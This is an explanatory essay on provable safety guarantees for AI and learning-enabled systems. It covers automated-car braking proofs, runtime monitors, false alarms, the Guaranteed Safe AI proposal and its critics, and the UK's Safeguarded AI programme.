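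The stop takes four seconds, not the two this calculation allows, because steady braking from 20 m/s gives an average speed of 10 m/s over the 40 metres. In that time, a car drifting at 0.5 m/s moves 2 metres, twice the width of the gap. A drift limit of 0.25 m/s on both cars would be enough, since neither could then cross the gap before the automated car had stopped.

If the monitor takes half a second to confirm that a car is drifting, the automated car stops after 4.5 seconds and the limit falls to 0.22 m/s. The automated car also travels another 10 metres, so a third car in the queue may need a limit.

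A driver who changes lanes in three seconds moves sideways at about 1 m/s and crosses the gap in one second. An alarm based on sideways movement would come about 3.5 seconds too late for a full stop. To stop in time, with half a second to confirm the movement and half a second to brake, the automated car would have to pass the queue at 2.5 m/s, or 9 km/h. Matching the speed of the queue would take less time than stopping, but it is a different fallback and would need its own proof.

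A fallback also has to work without the assumption that failed. If the window is open, the heater is too weak to keep the living room warm, whatever program controls it. The owner needs a second heater, or an alarm that brings somebody to close the window. Althoff and Magdici's automated car always has a verified stopping manoeuvre ready, but the proof of that manoeuvre relies on the same assumed limits on other road users. Seshia suggests switching to a weaker requirement. For example, a requirement to stop without leaving the lane depends on the brakes and the road surface but not on other drivers.

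### The cost of false alarms

A monitor can always be made more cautious. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) considers the extreme case of a monitor that raises a warning for every input. The neural network it guards is then safe but performs badly.

A monitor that is rarely wrong can still raise frequent false alarms. If it wrongly raises an alarm on one camera frame in a thousand, at 20 frames a second, it gives a false alarm every 50 seconds on average. If the car reacts only to three alarms in a row, and the errors are independent, false alarms fall to about one in a year and a half of continuous driving. This delays the reaction by a tenth of a second, or 2 metres at 20 m/s. However, the errors probably come in bursts, so the improvement would be much smaller.

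On Koschi and Althoff's drives near Munich, pedestrians appeared to exceed the assumed acceleration limit in about 7% of detections, often because of measurement errors. A car that braked to a stop each time could hardly drive in a city. The SPOT software drops the assumption only for that pedestrian, which disrupts driving much less than abandoning the whole plan.

### Questions for a reviewer

Someone who has to decide whether to rely on a published proof can ask five questions.

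1. **What may the environment do?** The answer should list the variables it controls, their limits, how fast they may change, and anything important that the model leaves out.
2. **What is the evidence for those limits?** It may be a physical law, a specification, a legal rule or data. Coverage figures should state whether they refer to single frames or whole runs.
3. **What share of the conditions was proved safe, refuted or left unresolved?** Unresolved cases are not evidence of safety, and a refutation in the model may be a false alarm.
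4. **Does the proof concern the real components or a surrogate?** If a learned model replaces the camera, the guarantee covers only the images that this model can generate.
5. **What happens when an assumption breaks?** A good answer names the monitor, the warning time and the fallback.

Most of these questions have clear answers for the colour version of the braking benchmark, which Akinwande and colleagues partly resolved. The environment may change only the sun's height, since the obstacle never moves and there is no other traffic. The evidence for how sunlight changes the image comes from simulated drives, with no real photographs. Of the groups of starting states, 47% were verified, 35% contain a failing run and 18% are unresolved. The proof uses the same perception and control networks that drive the simulated car, but a learned model generates its images.

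The study includes no monitor or fallback. The sun's height would be easy to monitor, since the date, time and position determine it. The assumption most likely to fail is that real images resemble the generated ones, and this is much harder to check on the road. A reviewer could accept the result as a proof about the networks and the image model for 47% of the groups, but should not accept it as evidence that a real car would stop.

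### Which guarantees are achievable

Bensalem and colleagues distinguish three kinds of guarantee for a system with a learned component. The strongest, a deterministic guarantee, rules out failure altogether, but they consider it infeasible in practice because the environment is too uncertain. A probabilistic guarantee puts an upper bound on the chance of failure, but they say practical methods for finding tight bounds are missing. They propose a statistical guarantee, which uses data to show, with a chosen confidence, that the error rate is below some limit.

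Bensalem and colleagues put a monitor beside the neural network. The monitor groups the network's past decisions by similarity and encloses each group in a box, which it labels as good or bad. It accepts a new decision that falls in a good box and rejects one that falls in a bad box. The researchers use the data in each box to bound the error rate there, and a second calculation to estimate how often future inputs will fall inside any box. They leave combining the two into one guarantee to future work.

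Such guarantees can be quite weak. Suppose a box is fixed in advance, and the next 1,000 decisions that fall in it are independent and all correct. With 99.9% confidence, the error rate in that box is at most 0.7%. At that limit, a network making 20 decisions a second in the box would make an error about every seven seconds on average.

The objection to deterministic guarantees is convincing as a claim about the real world, but it does not apply to a deterministic proof about a stated environment, such as the thermostat's. The statistical guarantee is also conditional, because it holds only if the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the data. Both approaches therefore depend on an assumption about the environment that somebody has to monitor.

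### Guaranteed safe AI

Some AI safety researchers want similar guarantees for much more general AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts besides the AI itself. A world model predicts how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a limit on the probability of harm. In the thermostat example, these correspond to the model of the room, the temperature limits and the verification tool.

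The proposal treats people as a nondeterministic part of the environment. An accurate model of human behaviour would be hard to understand, so the world model may instead give each person a set of possible behaviours. The verifier must then show that the AI is safe under all of these behaviours. More generally, the model should, where feasible, over-approximate the future effects that matter for safety.

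Dalrymple and colleagues also want the guarantee to reflect doubts about the world model. The verifier can consider many candidate models and weight each by its probability, or cover a set of possibilities if probabilities aren't available. In their simplest example, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, so a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one step a second and ε at one in a million, this lower bound is 92% after a day and about 7% after 30 days. The formula is valid only if the bound ε holds at each step regardless of what happened at earlier steps.

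Long guarantees therefore require extremely reliable models. One remedy in the proposal is to deploy the AI for a limited time, then shut it down or switch it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. The proposal also includes a monitor that looks for signs that the world model is wrong, and a trustworthy backup for systems that cannot simply be switched off, such as the controller of a moving car.

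### Whether anyone can build the world model

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that the most serious AI threats are too complex to turn into symbols. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing. To predict whether a new virus is harmful, Dickson says, one would have to simulate an entire human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Even with a good model, nobody could measure a body or a brain in enough detail to supply the starting conditions. Dickson adds that a proof about a machine does not show that the physical machine matches the one in the proof.

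A comment posted with Dickson's essay objects that the proposal includes much narrower goals, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. That goal requires a list of sequences and a model of the machine, but no simulated patients. The objection is fair, but part of Dickson's criticism is also fair, because Dalrymple and colleagues also describe an AI that would verify whether the risk of harmful uses of any given sequence stays below a limit, which requires knowledge of how molecules cause disease.

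Dickson's demand for precise simulation is too strong as a general rule. The thermostat's proof doesn't need a model of the wind or the walls, because they affect the room only through the heat loss. Such a proof instead requires the environment to act through a few variables with limits that are both true and tight. A chatbot's environment includes everything its readers might do with an answer, and nobody has proposed such limits for that. If the modelled readers may do anything, the proof fails, just as it does when other drivers may do anything.

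Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather ask directly which threats matter and why they would or wouldn't be a problem. Dalrymple and colleagues, who had anticipated this kind of objection, reply that every safety strategy depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. This is a good reason to write assumptions down, though they can still be false.

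They also argue, less persuasively, that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. A planner needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, whereas a verifier has to cover everything that might happen. People may also be unable to inspect the AI's own model of the world.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write world models, as a way to get them with little effort. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tested this on games and open-ended situations. Of 135 game models, 134 passed automatic checks that they were well formed, but only 28 exactly matched the reference model. The language models tended to add unsupported structure when modelling games, while most left out required structure when modelling open-ended situations.

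Leaving real behaviours out of the model is the greater danger for a safety proof, because the proof can then succeed when the real system is unsafe. Adding behaviours can also be a problem if the model gives the system an action it can't really take, since the proof could rely on that action to avoid an unsafe state.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, the largest public test of these ideas, has moved towards software. The UK's Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA) began the £59 million programme in 2024, with Dalrymple as director. The programme aimed to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verifying "gatekeeper".

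In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said the programme had cancelled its plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI because general AI models had improved faster than expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann says that the programme had moved £18 million from that plan to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

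According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has also dropped a planned second round of projects on systems that combine software with physical processes. The first-round projects continue, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, which will test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use. Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple remains as technical adviser. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

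ARIA attributes these changes to the pace of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, and does not report that attempts to model the physical world failed. The new focus suits formal proof better because software usually has a well-defined interface. It also means the programme will provide less evidence on the question that divides Dickson from Dalrymple and colleagues.

The thesis treats physical systems as a later goal, including designs in which a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller are certified together. Ammann expects that as AI takes over proof search, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to audit.
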